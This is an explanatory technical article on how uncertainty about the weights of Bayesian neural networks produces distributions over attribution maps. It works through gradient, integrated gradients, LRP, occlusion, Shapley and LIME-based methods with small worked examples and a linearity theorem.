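# Distributions over explanations in Bayesian neural networks

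## What are a Bayesian neural network and an attribution map?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. An attribution map gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel of an image, a score for how much it contributed to one output of the network. Researchers developed Bayesian networks to find out how far to trust a prediction, and attribution maps to find out what a prediction is based on. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) drew many networks from the distribution, computed an attribution map for each, and studied how the maps for the same input differ.

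### From one set of weights to a distribution

A neural network is a function f(x; W). It takes an input x of d numbers and returns one or more outputs, for instance a score per class, and the weights W settle which function it is. Training on a data set D usually ends with a single setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate:

Ŵ = the W that maximises log p(D | W) + log p(W)

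The term log p(D | W) is high when the network gives high probability to the labels in the training data. The term log p(W) comes from the prior, a distribution over weights that the researcher chooses before seeing the data. A common choice favours small weights. With a flat prior, only the fit to the data matters. Bykov and colleagues point out that the most common training objectives fit this scheme, including cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression. Ordinary training therefore has a Bayesian interpretation, in which it keeps only the weights at one peak of the posterior and discards the rest of the distribution.

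A Bayesian network keeps the rest. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data have come in:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / ∫ p(D | W′) p(W′) dW′

The numerator contains the same two factors as the MAP objective. The denominator, which statisticians call the evidence, adds up the numerator over every possible setting of the weights, so that the probabilities total one. To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior, and the result is the predictive distribution:

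p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | f(x; W)) p(W | D) dW

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes this as the averaged output of an infinite ensemble of networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. MAP training is a crude approximation of this average because it puts all the probability on Ŵ, leaving the output of only one network.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. Trying ten values for each weight takes ten million evaluations for a network with seven weights, and for a million weights the number is a one followed by a million zeros. The evidence, an integral over that whole space, is the same constant for every W, and *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026), a physics paper, argues that most practical algorithms can avoid computing it. On that account, the hard part is drawing weights from the posterior, because nothing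 obvious indicates where in the space the probability lies. The usual explanation is instead that the evidence is hard to compute.

Even a very small network can have a posterior with several separate peaks. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) treats the posterior of a seven-parameter network, with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, in this way. One cause is that swapping the two hidden neurons, together with their weights, does not change the function the network computes, so a peak at one setting of the parameters normally has a twin at another. Such twins do not affect an explanation, because both settings compute the same function, but peaks at which the network computes a different function can.

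In practice, researchers draw weights from an approximate posterior, a tractable distribution that stands in for the exact one. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes a deep ensemble as several networks trained independently from different random starts. MC dropout switches off random units while the network is making predictions, so each pattern of missing units gives a different network. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network and sets its width by the curvature of the training loss there. With any of these methods, one complete setting of the weights is called a posterior sample. It is an ordinary network, so any tool that works on ordinary networks works on it.

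The spread of the posterior represents uncertainty about the model, which is only part of the uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the data themselves. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) gives the outcome of a dice toss as an example. Studying a fair die further does not improve a forecast of the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge about the model. Someone who has seen only five throws of an unfamiliar die does not know whether it is loaded, but five hundred more would greatly reduce that uncertainty. In a neural network, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the weights, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that fixing the weights removes it.

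Both kinds of uncertainty can produce the same averaged prediction. Suppose two equally probable posterior samples each estimate the probability that a patch of tissue shows cancer. Their average is 0.5 if both output 0.5, but also if one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a measure that separates these cases. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 1 bit in both cases. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 1 bit when both networks output 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when they disagree. The remainder is epistemic, so it is zero in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second. The output of a single trained network can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, even when it is close to 0.5.

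### Scores for the features of one input

An attribution method is a rule that takes a network and an input and returns one score per feature. Bykov and colleagues write it as an operator T that turns the network's output function into a relevance function:

R(x; W) = T[f(·; W)](x)

Here R(x; W) is a vector of d scores, one for each input feature. For a classifier, we first pick an output, usually the score of the class in question, and from here on f stands for that output. The attribution map is R(x; W) arranged in the shape of the input. For images, it is usually a heatmap, with red for features that raise the chosen output and blue for features that lower it.

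The simplest method takes the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, as the score of feature i. This is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes a little and everything else stays put. A rate of change is not yet a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for one and 10 for the other, whatever the sums involved. But for a person who puts 1,000 into x₁ and 10 into x₂, the first investment yields 1,050 and the second only 100. Gradient times input gives those figures, since it multiplies each rate by the value the feature actually has:

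Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both methods look at the slope only at x. Where the output has levelled off, the slope can be close to zero for a feature that did a great deal to bring the output up to that level. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line that runs to x from a reference input x′, which represents the absence of the features (often all zeros, which in many image formats means a black picture):

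Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, but the map depends on the reference x′. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Neither map is wrong, because they account for different changes in the output. The first change starts with both features at 0, and the second starts with x₁ already at 1.

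Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes a feature, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

For images, researchers often cover a whole patch instead of one pixel. Ancona and colleagues find that the patch size strongly affects the map, and that the method slows as the number of features grows, because each removal requires another run of the network.

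Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with an ordinary forward pass and then works backwards. The chosen output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value, f(x). Each layer passes its relevance down to the layer below until it reaches the input, and the total has to stay the same at every step:

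f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (over one layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (over the layer below) = … = the sum of the feature scores

This conservation rule leaves a lot open. Bach and colleagues themselves give a way of splitting up a linear classifier's output that obeys it and yet gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so that no feature ever counts as evidence against. That is not a believable account of most decisions. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing up each neuron's relevance, and the basic one, LRP-0, divides it in proportion to what each lower neuron put in:

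Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to neuron j in the layer above. The scores can become very large when the denominator is near zero, so the LRP-ε variant adds a small constant to it. Another variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-CMP applies different rules in different layers.

In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are very common, LRP-0 gives the gradient times the input. A ReLU passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so its output divided by its incoming sum is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as its slope. When the LRP-0 proportions are multiplied together down through the layers, the activations in between cancel, leaving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that this result requires the denominators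 to include the biases (constants that neurons add to their incoming sums). The biases then absorb some of the relevance, so the feature scores need not add up to f(x). According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), exact conservation holds when there are no bias terms.

### A map worked out by hand

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden ReLUs and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃), f = 2h₁ + 3h₂

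Let the input be (3, 1, 2). Then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 because 1 − 2 is negative, and the output is 4.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. All of the output came through h₁, so h₁ receives the whole 4 and h₂ receives 0. The input to h₁ was 2, the sum of 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. So x₁ receives 4 · 3/2 = 6, x₂ receives 4 · (−1)/2 = −2, and x₃ receives 0. The gradient at this input is (2, −2, 0), and multiplying it feature by feature with the input (3, 1, 2) gives the same three values.

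| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0, 0) | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input here because a ReLU network without biases has the same gradient everywhere along the line from zero to x. For the same reason, the scores from gradient times input add up to the output. This network is not linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they write that the scores add up to the output only for linear models.

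Occlusion differs most from the other methods on x₃. At the given input, h₂ is off, and a small change in x₃ does nothing. But setting x₃ to zero switches h₂ on and raises the output to 7. So x₃ was holding the output down, which the gradient at x does not show. Disagreements like this are common. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree because they define attribution differently, so they would still disagree even if we knew exactly which weights were right.

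Uncertainty about the weights is a separate problem, which arises even when the attribution method is fixed. Suppose that in every training example x₃ equalled x₁ − x₂ and x₂ never exceeded x₃, a pattern that the input (3, 1, 2) also fits. A second network that differs from the original only in having h₁ = ReLU(x₃) gives the same output on every training example. Both networks also output 4 for (3, 1, 2), but the second network's LRP-0 map is (0, 0, 4), while the original's is (6, −2, 0). The two networks have equal likelihoods on the training data, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their posterior densities equals the ratio of their prior densities. Telling them apart by their outputs requires an input that breaks the pattern, such as (3, 1, 0), for which the original outputs 7 and the second network outputs 3.

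Someone who had trained only the original network would get the scores 6, −2 and 0 every time they computed the map, because the relevance is a deterministic function of the input when the weights are fixed, as Bykov and colleagues note. The map would be the same whether or not the training data had ruled out every other setting of the weights.

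## How does uncertainty about weights become a distribution over explanations?

Suppose the posterior contains only the two networks whose LRP-0 maps for the input (3, 1, 2) are (6, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Suppose also that the first has a higher prior probability, so that their posterior probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The explanation distribution for this input then assigns probability 0.7 to the first map and 0.3 to the second.

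### The exact definition

A real posterior usually spreads over a continuum of weights. Any single map then tends to have probability zero, as any exact height does in a population, so the definition has to give probabilities to sets of maps. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a construction that probability theorists call a push-forward. Fix the input x, the attribution method and the output to explain, so that every setting of the weights W determines one map R(x; W). For a set A of maps,

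Q(A) = q({W : R(x; W) lies in A})

where q is the approximate posterior. To find the probability of A, gather all the weights whose maps fall in A and take their total probability under q. If A contains every map with a positive score for x₃, its probability in the example is 0.3. Two settings that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons have the same map, so their probabilities add up. With the exact posterior in place of q, the same formula gives what Chen and colleagues call the ideal explanation distribution, and the gap between the two depends on the approximation.

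The definition requires only that the attribution method be measurable, meaning that the set of weights whose explanations fall in A has a well-defined probability. An attribution map may jump when a tiny change in the weights switches a ReLU on, and Q need not have a density. For a fixed input, a finite ReLU network has only finitely many patterns of active and inactive units. Chen and colleagues rely on this for occlusion and for Grad-CAM, a method that weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by the gradient of the class score.

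The distribution over weights, q, also doesn't need a formula. Nobody can write down the density of a deep ensemble, but each member results from a random initialization and a random order of training examples. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the ensemble's distribution over weights as a push-forward too, obtained by passing the random initialization and ordering through the training procedure. The probability of a set of explanation maps is then how often retraining from scratch would produce a network whose map is in that set.

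Bykov and colleagues wrote the distribution differently:

p(R | x, D) = ∫ R(x; W) p(W | D) dW

Read literally, the right-hand side is the mean map, a single vector of d numbers, rather than a distribution, because it multiplies every map by its posterior density and adds up the results. In the example, the mean is 0.7 · (6, −2, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 0, 4) = (4.2, −1.4, 1.2), which is neither network's map. The intended meaning is clear from the paper's next sentence, which describes obtaining relevance samples by drawing weights from the posterior. That procedure does sample from the push-forward. Replacing R(x; W) under the integral with δ(R − R(x; W)), a point mass at the map for W, would make the formula match it. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which use the sampled maps.

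### Drawing maps, and what it costs

For a network of useful size, Q has no closed form, so researchers sample from it:

1. Fix the input, the output to explain and the attribution method with all its settings, such as the reference input for integrated gradients.
2. Draw one posterior sample.
3. Compute the attribution map of that network in the ordinary way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N maps.

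Every map has to explain the same output class across all N networks. If each map explained the class its network scored highest, one might be for "3" and another for "8", and the spread would mix disagreement about the evidence with disagreement about the class. Chen and colleagues used the true class throughout their experiments. The weights also have to stay the same within each map. Occlusion and integrated gradients run the network many times to produce a single map, so drawing a new MC dropout mask for each run would combine several networks in one map.

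As N grows, the average of any quantity over the sampled maps converges to its expected value under Q, if that value is finite. The error bounds on sampling describe how quickly it converges.

According to Bykov and colleagues, computing N maps takes O(N · C) time, where C is the time for one attribution. Percentiles add O(d · N log N), because they require sorting N scores at each of d features. A mean needs only a running total. With MC dropout, C is close to its value for an ordinary network, since the only extra work is drawing a mask and multiplying by it. A deep ensemble takes much more computation because it requires training several networks first. For one of their tests, Bykov and colleagues trained 100 networks and drew 100 maps for each of 10,000 images, a million maps in total. Chen and colleagues used five ensemble members, or 20 samples for MC dropout and the Laplace approximation.

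### Agreement on the output, disagreement on the evidence

Uncertainty about the weights can make an explanation uncertain even when the variance of the prediction is zero. Suppose the network is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the posterior puts probability ½ on the weights (1, 0) and ½ on (0, 1). At the input (1, 1), both networks output 1, so the prediction has no variance. But gradient times input gives (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. LRP-0, occlusion and integrated gradients from a zero reference give the same two maps, since the network is linear and has no bias.

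Such a posterior can arise when x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, perhaps because two instruments recorded the same length. If the target equals that shared value, all weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. A prior that allows only one nonzero weight leaves just (1, 0) and (0, 1). A Gaussian prior leaves the whole line of weights (½ + t, ½ − t), where t has a Gaussian distribution around zero. Every network on that line also outputs 1. The prior therefore largely determines the shape of the explanation distribution in this example, and more data of the same kind would not reduce its influence.

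The explanation distribution has to be a joint distribution over whole maps, because separate distributions for each feature leave out how the scores are related. In the either-or posterior, each feature has a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) never occur. If the two scores were independent, each of these maps would occur a quarter of the time, with outputs of 0 and 2. Each feature's histogram would look the same with or without independence.

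Networks in the posterior can also give different outputs but the same explanation. If the posterior contains f = x₁ + 1 and f = x₁ − 1, the outputs at x₁ = 1 are 2 and 0, but gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 1 in both networks.

### A case with an exact solution

For some models one can write the explanation distribution down without drawing any samples. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, worked out the distribution of its Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the players. In attribution, the players are the features, and a value function ν(S) gives the output that is available when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount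 by which the output changes when that feature joins, taken over all orders in which features can join. With two features,

φ₁ = ½[ν({1}) − ν(∅)] + ½[ν({1, 2}) − ν({2})]

The formula contains nothing except sums, differences and fixed weights. For a Gaussian process the values of ν are jointly Gaussian, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian too. The whole map therefore has the distribution

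φ ~ N(Am, AKAᵀ)

where m lists the expected values of ν for all 2ᵈ sets of features, K holds their covariances, and A is the fixed matrix of Shapley weights.

The two-feature network with a Gaussian prior is a Gaussian process, so the formula applies to it. Suppose an unknown feature counts as zero and each weight has prior variance ½. After training, the Shapley values are (½ + t, ½ − t), where t has variance ¼. Their mean is (½, ½), each has variance ¼, and their covariance is −¼. The either-or posterior has the same mean, variances and covariance, but it gives zero probability to (½, ½), where the Gaussian has its highest density. So a mean and a covariance matrix, which determine a Gaussian completely, don't in general determine the explanation distribution of a neural network.

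The choice of ν can matter even more than the posterior. Chau and colleagues define ν(S) as the expected output given the known features, under the distribution of the data. If x₁ always equals x₂, knowing either feature reveals the other, so ν is 1 for both networks in the either-or posterior once either feature is known. If the average output over the data is zero, both networks have the Shapley values (½, ½), and the explanation distribution shrinks to a single map. Sarpong and Commey point out that this definition agrees with substituting reference values for absent features only when the features are independent. Substitution shows which input each network uses, while the conditional expectation gives credit to any input that carries the information. An explanation distribution therefore depends on the attribution method, and a narrow one doesn't prove that the networks work alike.

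On a breast cancer data set with 569 patients and 30 features, Chau and colleagues found two features, "worst fractal dimension" and "worst perimeter", whose mean contributions to one prediction were about equal in size. The model was much less certain about the first feature's contribution. They caution that their algorithms may not carry over to Bayesian neural networks, whose explanations are no longer Gaussian processes.

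### When the attribution method is random too

Some attribution methods return a different map each time, even for one fixed network. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the scores. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, often has to sample the sets of features, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. For a fixed network, *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) traces the uncertainty of surrogate explanations to the finite number of altered copies, the randomness in choosing them, the surrogate's imperfect fit and noise in the network's predictions.

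BayesLIME, which *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced, also has a posterior, and the name invites confusion. Its posterior is over the coefficients β of the surrogate. In the form that Chugh and colleagues set out,

f(z) = z · β + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

β ~ N(β̂, σ²V) after the runs, with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, which is larger the closer z is to the original input, the rows of Z are the copies, and Π holds their weights. Each additional copy adds a term to the matrix inside the brackets, so V can only shrink. With a single feature that equals 1 in all n copies, each of weight 1, V is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 after 9 runs of the network and 0.01 after 99. More runs of the same network reduce this uncertainty, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the network's own weights.

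A measure of this kind can still be useful. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* used BayesLIME's confidence to choose among explanations of handwritten digits and, for comparison, used LIME's usual measure of fit. It then covered the pixels that the chosen explanations ranked as most important and asked 31 people to read the digits. They misread 30.7% of the digits with BayesLIME's pixels covered and 25.7% with LIME's. The confident explanations apparently identified somewhat more informative pixels, but a test like this cannot show whether another network that fits the training data would use the same pixels.

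If a random method explains a Bayesian network, both sources of variation enter the maps. Let ξ stand for the random choices inside the method, independent of the weights. Chen and colleagues then draw W and ξ together and apply the law of total variance to each feature's score:

Var(Rᵢ) = Var_W(E_ξ[Rᵢ | W]) + E_W[Var_ξ(Rᵢ | W)]

The first term, the model's share, is the variance across networks of each network's average score over many runs. The second term, the method's share, is the variance between runs on the same network, averaged over the networks.

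Suppose that two networks are equally probable. LIME gives a feature a score of 0.9 or 1.1 on the first network and −0.1 or 0.1 on the second, with each score equally likely. The average scores for the two networks are 1 and 0, and the variance of these averages, 0.25, is the model's share of the total variance. The runs on each network have a variance of 0.01, which is the method's share, so the total is 0.26. A researcher who ran LIME once per network might see 0.9 and 0.1, and could not tell how much of the difference came from the networks. Chen and colleagues paired each network with one LIME run of 128 altered copies, and note that this estimates only the total. Separating the shares takes several runs per network. With K runs per network, the variance of the network averages still includes 1/K of the method's share, which the researcher has to subtract.

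When the model is a Gaussian process, the variance of the Shapley values can be split in closed form. Chau and colleagues combine their own method with BayesSHAP, the Shapley counterpart of BayesLIME. For a given noise level σ², the variance is then the sum of a part from the Gaussian process and a part from sampling the sets of features. On California house prices, with eight features, the sampling part was about the same for every feature, while the part from the Gaussian process varied. More data and more sets of features generally reduced both parts, though the sampling part fell more.

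### Noise without a posterior

Adding noise to the inputs or weights of a single trained network can also produce many maps. SmoothGrad perturbs the input repeatedly and averages the gradients. NoiseGrad multiplies the weights by random factors, such as Gaussian ones centred on 1. Both are meant to produce a cleaner map, because a deep network's gradients can fluctuate erratically between neighbouring inputs. Bykov and colleagues, some of whom had also developed NoiseGrad, say it differs from their Bayesian method because its noise has no connection to a posterior.

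Suppose training the two-feature network ends at the weights (1, 0). NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by a random factor, which might give (1.2, 0) or (0.9, 0). The second weight stays zero whatever the factor, so x₂ never receives any relevance, and NoiseGrad cannot reach the alternative network (0, 1), which fits the data just as well. The output also changes to 1.2 or 0.9, values that the training data rule out. SmoothGrad produces no variation, because the gradient of a linear network is the same at every input.

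The two kinds of spread also respond differently to new data. A training example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and target 1 rules out the network (0, 1), leaving only one map in the explanation distribution. NoiseGrad's spread doesn't change, because the researcher sets it.

MC dropout is a borderline case. It also perturbs one trained network at a chosen rate. The argument for treating its masks as posterior samples is that training with dropout approximately fits a distribution over the weights to the data. The meaning of the resulting maps therefore depends on how good that approximation is.

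### Explaining the uncertainty of a prediction

A different line of work produces maps that show which features make a prediction uncertain. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from the same material, a collection of ordinary attribution maps, and compute their covariance. The reason this works is simple when the scores in each map add up to the output. The variance of the output is then the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix of the scores:

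Var(f) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

For the either-or posterior, the two variances of ¼ and the two covariances of −¼ add up to zero, as they should.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the variance of each feature's score, and call it the uncertainty attribution. They write that uncertainty in the explanation can be equated with attribution of the predictive uncertainty if the attribution method is linear and conserves the output. They exclude LIME and sampled versions of SHAP. The two-feature example meets both conditions, but its diagonal is (¼, ¼), which assigns a total of ½ to a prediction whose variance is zero. The diagonal correctly describes how much each score varies, but a full account of the predictive variance also needs the covariances.

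The Shapley values of the output's variance also differ from the variance of the output's Shapley values. To divide up the variance, let ν(S) be the variance of the output when the features in S keep their values and the others are set to zero. In the either-or posterior, this is 0 for no features, ¼ for either feature alone and 0 for both. The Shapley values of the variance are therefore ½(¼ − 0) + ½(0 − ¼) = 0 for each feature, while the variance of the Shapley values is ¼ for each. Chau and colleagues prove that, in general, the order of the two operations changes the result for the variance but not for the mean.

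Uncertainty can be attributed to input features without a posterior. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features that the network extracts from it. It treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an uncertain prediction, and weights each input feature's reconstruction error by that feature's importance for the prediction. In one case, a screening model wrongly classified a 71-year-old smoker as having lung cancer, and the yes-or-no feature "smoker" accounted for 0.48 of a total uncertainty score of 0.916. An oncologist took this to mean that the doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. The attribution is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't show whether other networks that fit the same data would rely on smoking to the same degree.

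### Many inputs, or one surrogate

Researchers also study how maps differ across a data set, keeping the network fixed and varying the input. For the network with weights (1, 0), gradient times input gives (x₁, 0), so the spread of the first score over the data is the spread of x₁. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method for clustering attribution maps, was first applied to maps of many training images from one network, where clusters can reveal that the network relies on a watermark in some images. Bykov and colleagues applied it to maps of one image from many networks sampled from the posterior, where clusters show whether the networks that fit the data all rely on the watermark in that image.

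A global ranking of features can combine variation across inputs with variation across the posterior. Such rankings usually average each feature's absolute score over many inputs. Chau and colleagues compared two Bayesian versions on the breast cancer data, one that also averages the absolute scores over the posterior and one that takes the absolute value of each posterior mean. Only the first ranked "worst fractal dimension" above "worst concave points". A score that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has a mean of zero but a mean absolute value of 1, so a feature can rank high in the first version largely because its score is uncertain.

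Finally, one can fit a single simple model to the predictions of the whole posterior. In the two-feature example, the average network is ½x₁ + ½x₂, so a linear surrogate has coefficients (½, ½). A posterior with all its probability on the weights (½, ½) would give the same surrogate, because averaging removes the disagreement between networks before the surrogate is fitted. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) look for the interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, that best reproduces the predictions of a Bayesian reference model. They note that the explanation shows uncertainty about the parameters only if one fits the simple model to multiple posterior draws.

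KL-LIME does exactly that, although its description can suggest a single surrogate. Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, presents it as a way to project the information in the predictive distribution onto a simpler model. In the actual procedure, each posterior sample W⁽ˡ⁾ gets its own surrogate:

β⁽ˡ⁾ = the β that minimises (1/M) Σᵢ KL[p(y | zᵢ, W⁽ˡ⁾) ‖ p(y | zᵢ, β)] + Ω(β)

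The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the surrogate's predicted probabilities are from the network's on M altered copies of the input, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. Fitting the surrogate is the attribution method here, and the coefficient vectors β⁽ˡ⁾ together form a sampled explanation distribution.

Peltola tried this on a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with 100 dropout samples and 1,000 altered copies of the image. Every sample is run on every copy, so one explanation takes 100,000 runs of the network. For an 8 that the network misread as a 3, the mean coefficients on the left of the upper loop favoured an 8, and those on the right-hand side of the digit favoured a 3. The coefficients varied most on the left of the upper loop, where the evidence for the correct answer was. Even complex surrogates levelled off at about 0.85 on a scale of explanatory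 power where 1 is a perfect match, so this distribution leaves out part of the networks' behaviour.

Afrabandpey and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 dropout samples and compared a network early in training with the same network at the end. Early on, the upper loop of a digit counted as evidence for a 3 in two of the three sampled maps they display and for an 8 in the third. After full training, the samples largely agreed on which parts of the digit favoured which class, and most of the remaining variation was in the size of the scores.

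## When does the average explanation explain the average prediction?

The simplest summary of an explanation distribution is the mean explanation, the average score of each feature over the sampled maps. For the maps (6, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 4), it was (4.2, −1.4, 1.2). This is also the map for the average of the two networks' outputs, 0.7f₁ + 0.3f₂, though neither network has it individually. The gradient of that average at the input (3, 1, 2) is (1.4, −1.4, 0.6), and multiplying it by the input gives the same scores. Bykov and colleagues prove that averaging the maps and explaining the average output give the same result for some attribution methods. For others, the results differ.

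### The lemma and the theorem

Lemma 3.1 in their paper makes two assumptions about the operator T that turns an output function into a map. T has to be linear, so that T[af + bg] = aT[f] + bT[g]. It also has to be the same operator for every posterior sample, so that the weights affect the map only through the output function. Then

T[E_W f(·; W)](x) = E_W[T[f(·; W)](x)] = E_W[R(x; W)]

The left-hand side is the map of the mean output, and the right-hand side is the mean explanation. For a finite number of networks, the equality follows from linearity.

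*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the straight line of integrated gradients with a path along which changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it. Its linearity result requires all the networks to share the same causal graph and the same mechanisms linking the features. An ensemble trained on one data set meets this condition because the graph and the mechanisms are properties of the data, so every network uses the same path. If the path followed each network's own gradients, it would generally differ between networks and the result would not apply.

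Theorem 3.1 applies the lemma to the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-0 in ReLU networks. The equality is claimed only for almost every input x because ReLU networks have kinks. For example, ReLU(x − w) has slope 0 when x is below w and slope 1 when x is above w, but no slope at x = w.

The proof fixes an input and considers the networks that have a kink there. If their total posterior probability is zero, they contribute nothing to the average, and the lemma applies to the rest. The exceptions are inputs where that probability is positive. To show that these inputs have zero volume, the proof draws an input and a network at random. Each network's kinks have zero volume, so the probability that the input is at a kink of the network is zero. If the exceptions had positive volume, this probability would be positive.

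Suppose w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every network has a kink, but the probability that it falls at any particular x is zero. For x between 0 and 1, the average output is x²/2, which is smooth and has slope x. If w is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the inputs 0 and 1 are exceptions, and the average function also has kinks there.

The argument about kinks isn't quite enough for a posterior with infinitely many networks, because a derivative is a limit, and linearity alone doesn't allow us to exchange a limit with an average over infinitely many functions. The exchange fails, for example, if we replace ReLU(x − w) with a step that is 0 below w and 1 above it, with w again uniform between 0 and 1. Each step has slope 0 except at one point, so the average slope is 0. But the average of the steps is x, which has slope 1. The paper assumes weak differentiability, which excludes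 steps, but its proof uses the assumption only to show that the kinks have zero volume.

What allows the exchange is a limit on how fast the outputs can change. Suppose that near x

|f(x + h; W) − f(x; W)| ≤ L(W) · |h|

and that L(W) has a finite mean over the posterior. The dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about exchanging limits and averages, then gives the equality. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) note that the product of the norms of a network's layers bounds its rate of change. Under a Gaussian distribution over the weights, such as the Laplace approximation, that product has a finite mean. MC dropout has finitely many masks and a deep ensemble in use has finitely many members, so for them plain linearity is enough. The theorem therefore holds for the usual approximate posteriors, but the published proof leaves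 out this step.

In practice, the theorem saves memory. Explaining the mean output directly requires holding the parameters and computational graphs of all the sampled networks at once, as Bykov and colleagues point out. With the theorem, one can process a single network, add its map to a running total and discard the network before loading the next. The number of passes through the networks stays the same. The shortcut adds no error, because the mean of N maps is exactly the map of those N networks' mean output, for any N.

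### Which methods meet the condition

The gradient is linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Gradient times input is also linear because it multiplies the gradient by the same x for every network. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a line, so it is linear too if the reference input is the same for every network.

Occlusion and Shapley values are linear too. Lin and colleagues write them as

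φ = Av

where v lists the network's outputs for every set of known features and A is a fixed matrix. They consider three ways of filling in the missing features: from a reference input, from the values those features take in the data, or from their values in the data given the known features. Each way averages f over a distribution that is the same for every network, so v is linear in f. No derivative is involved, and the equality holds at every input for which the mean outputs exist.

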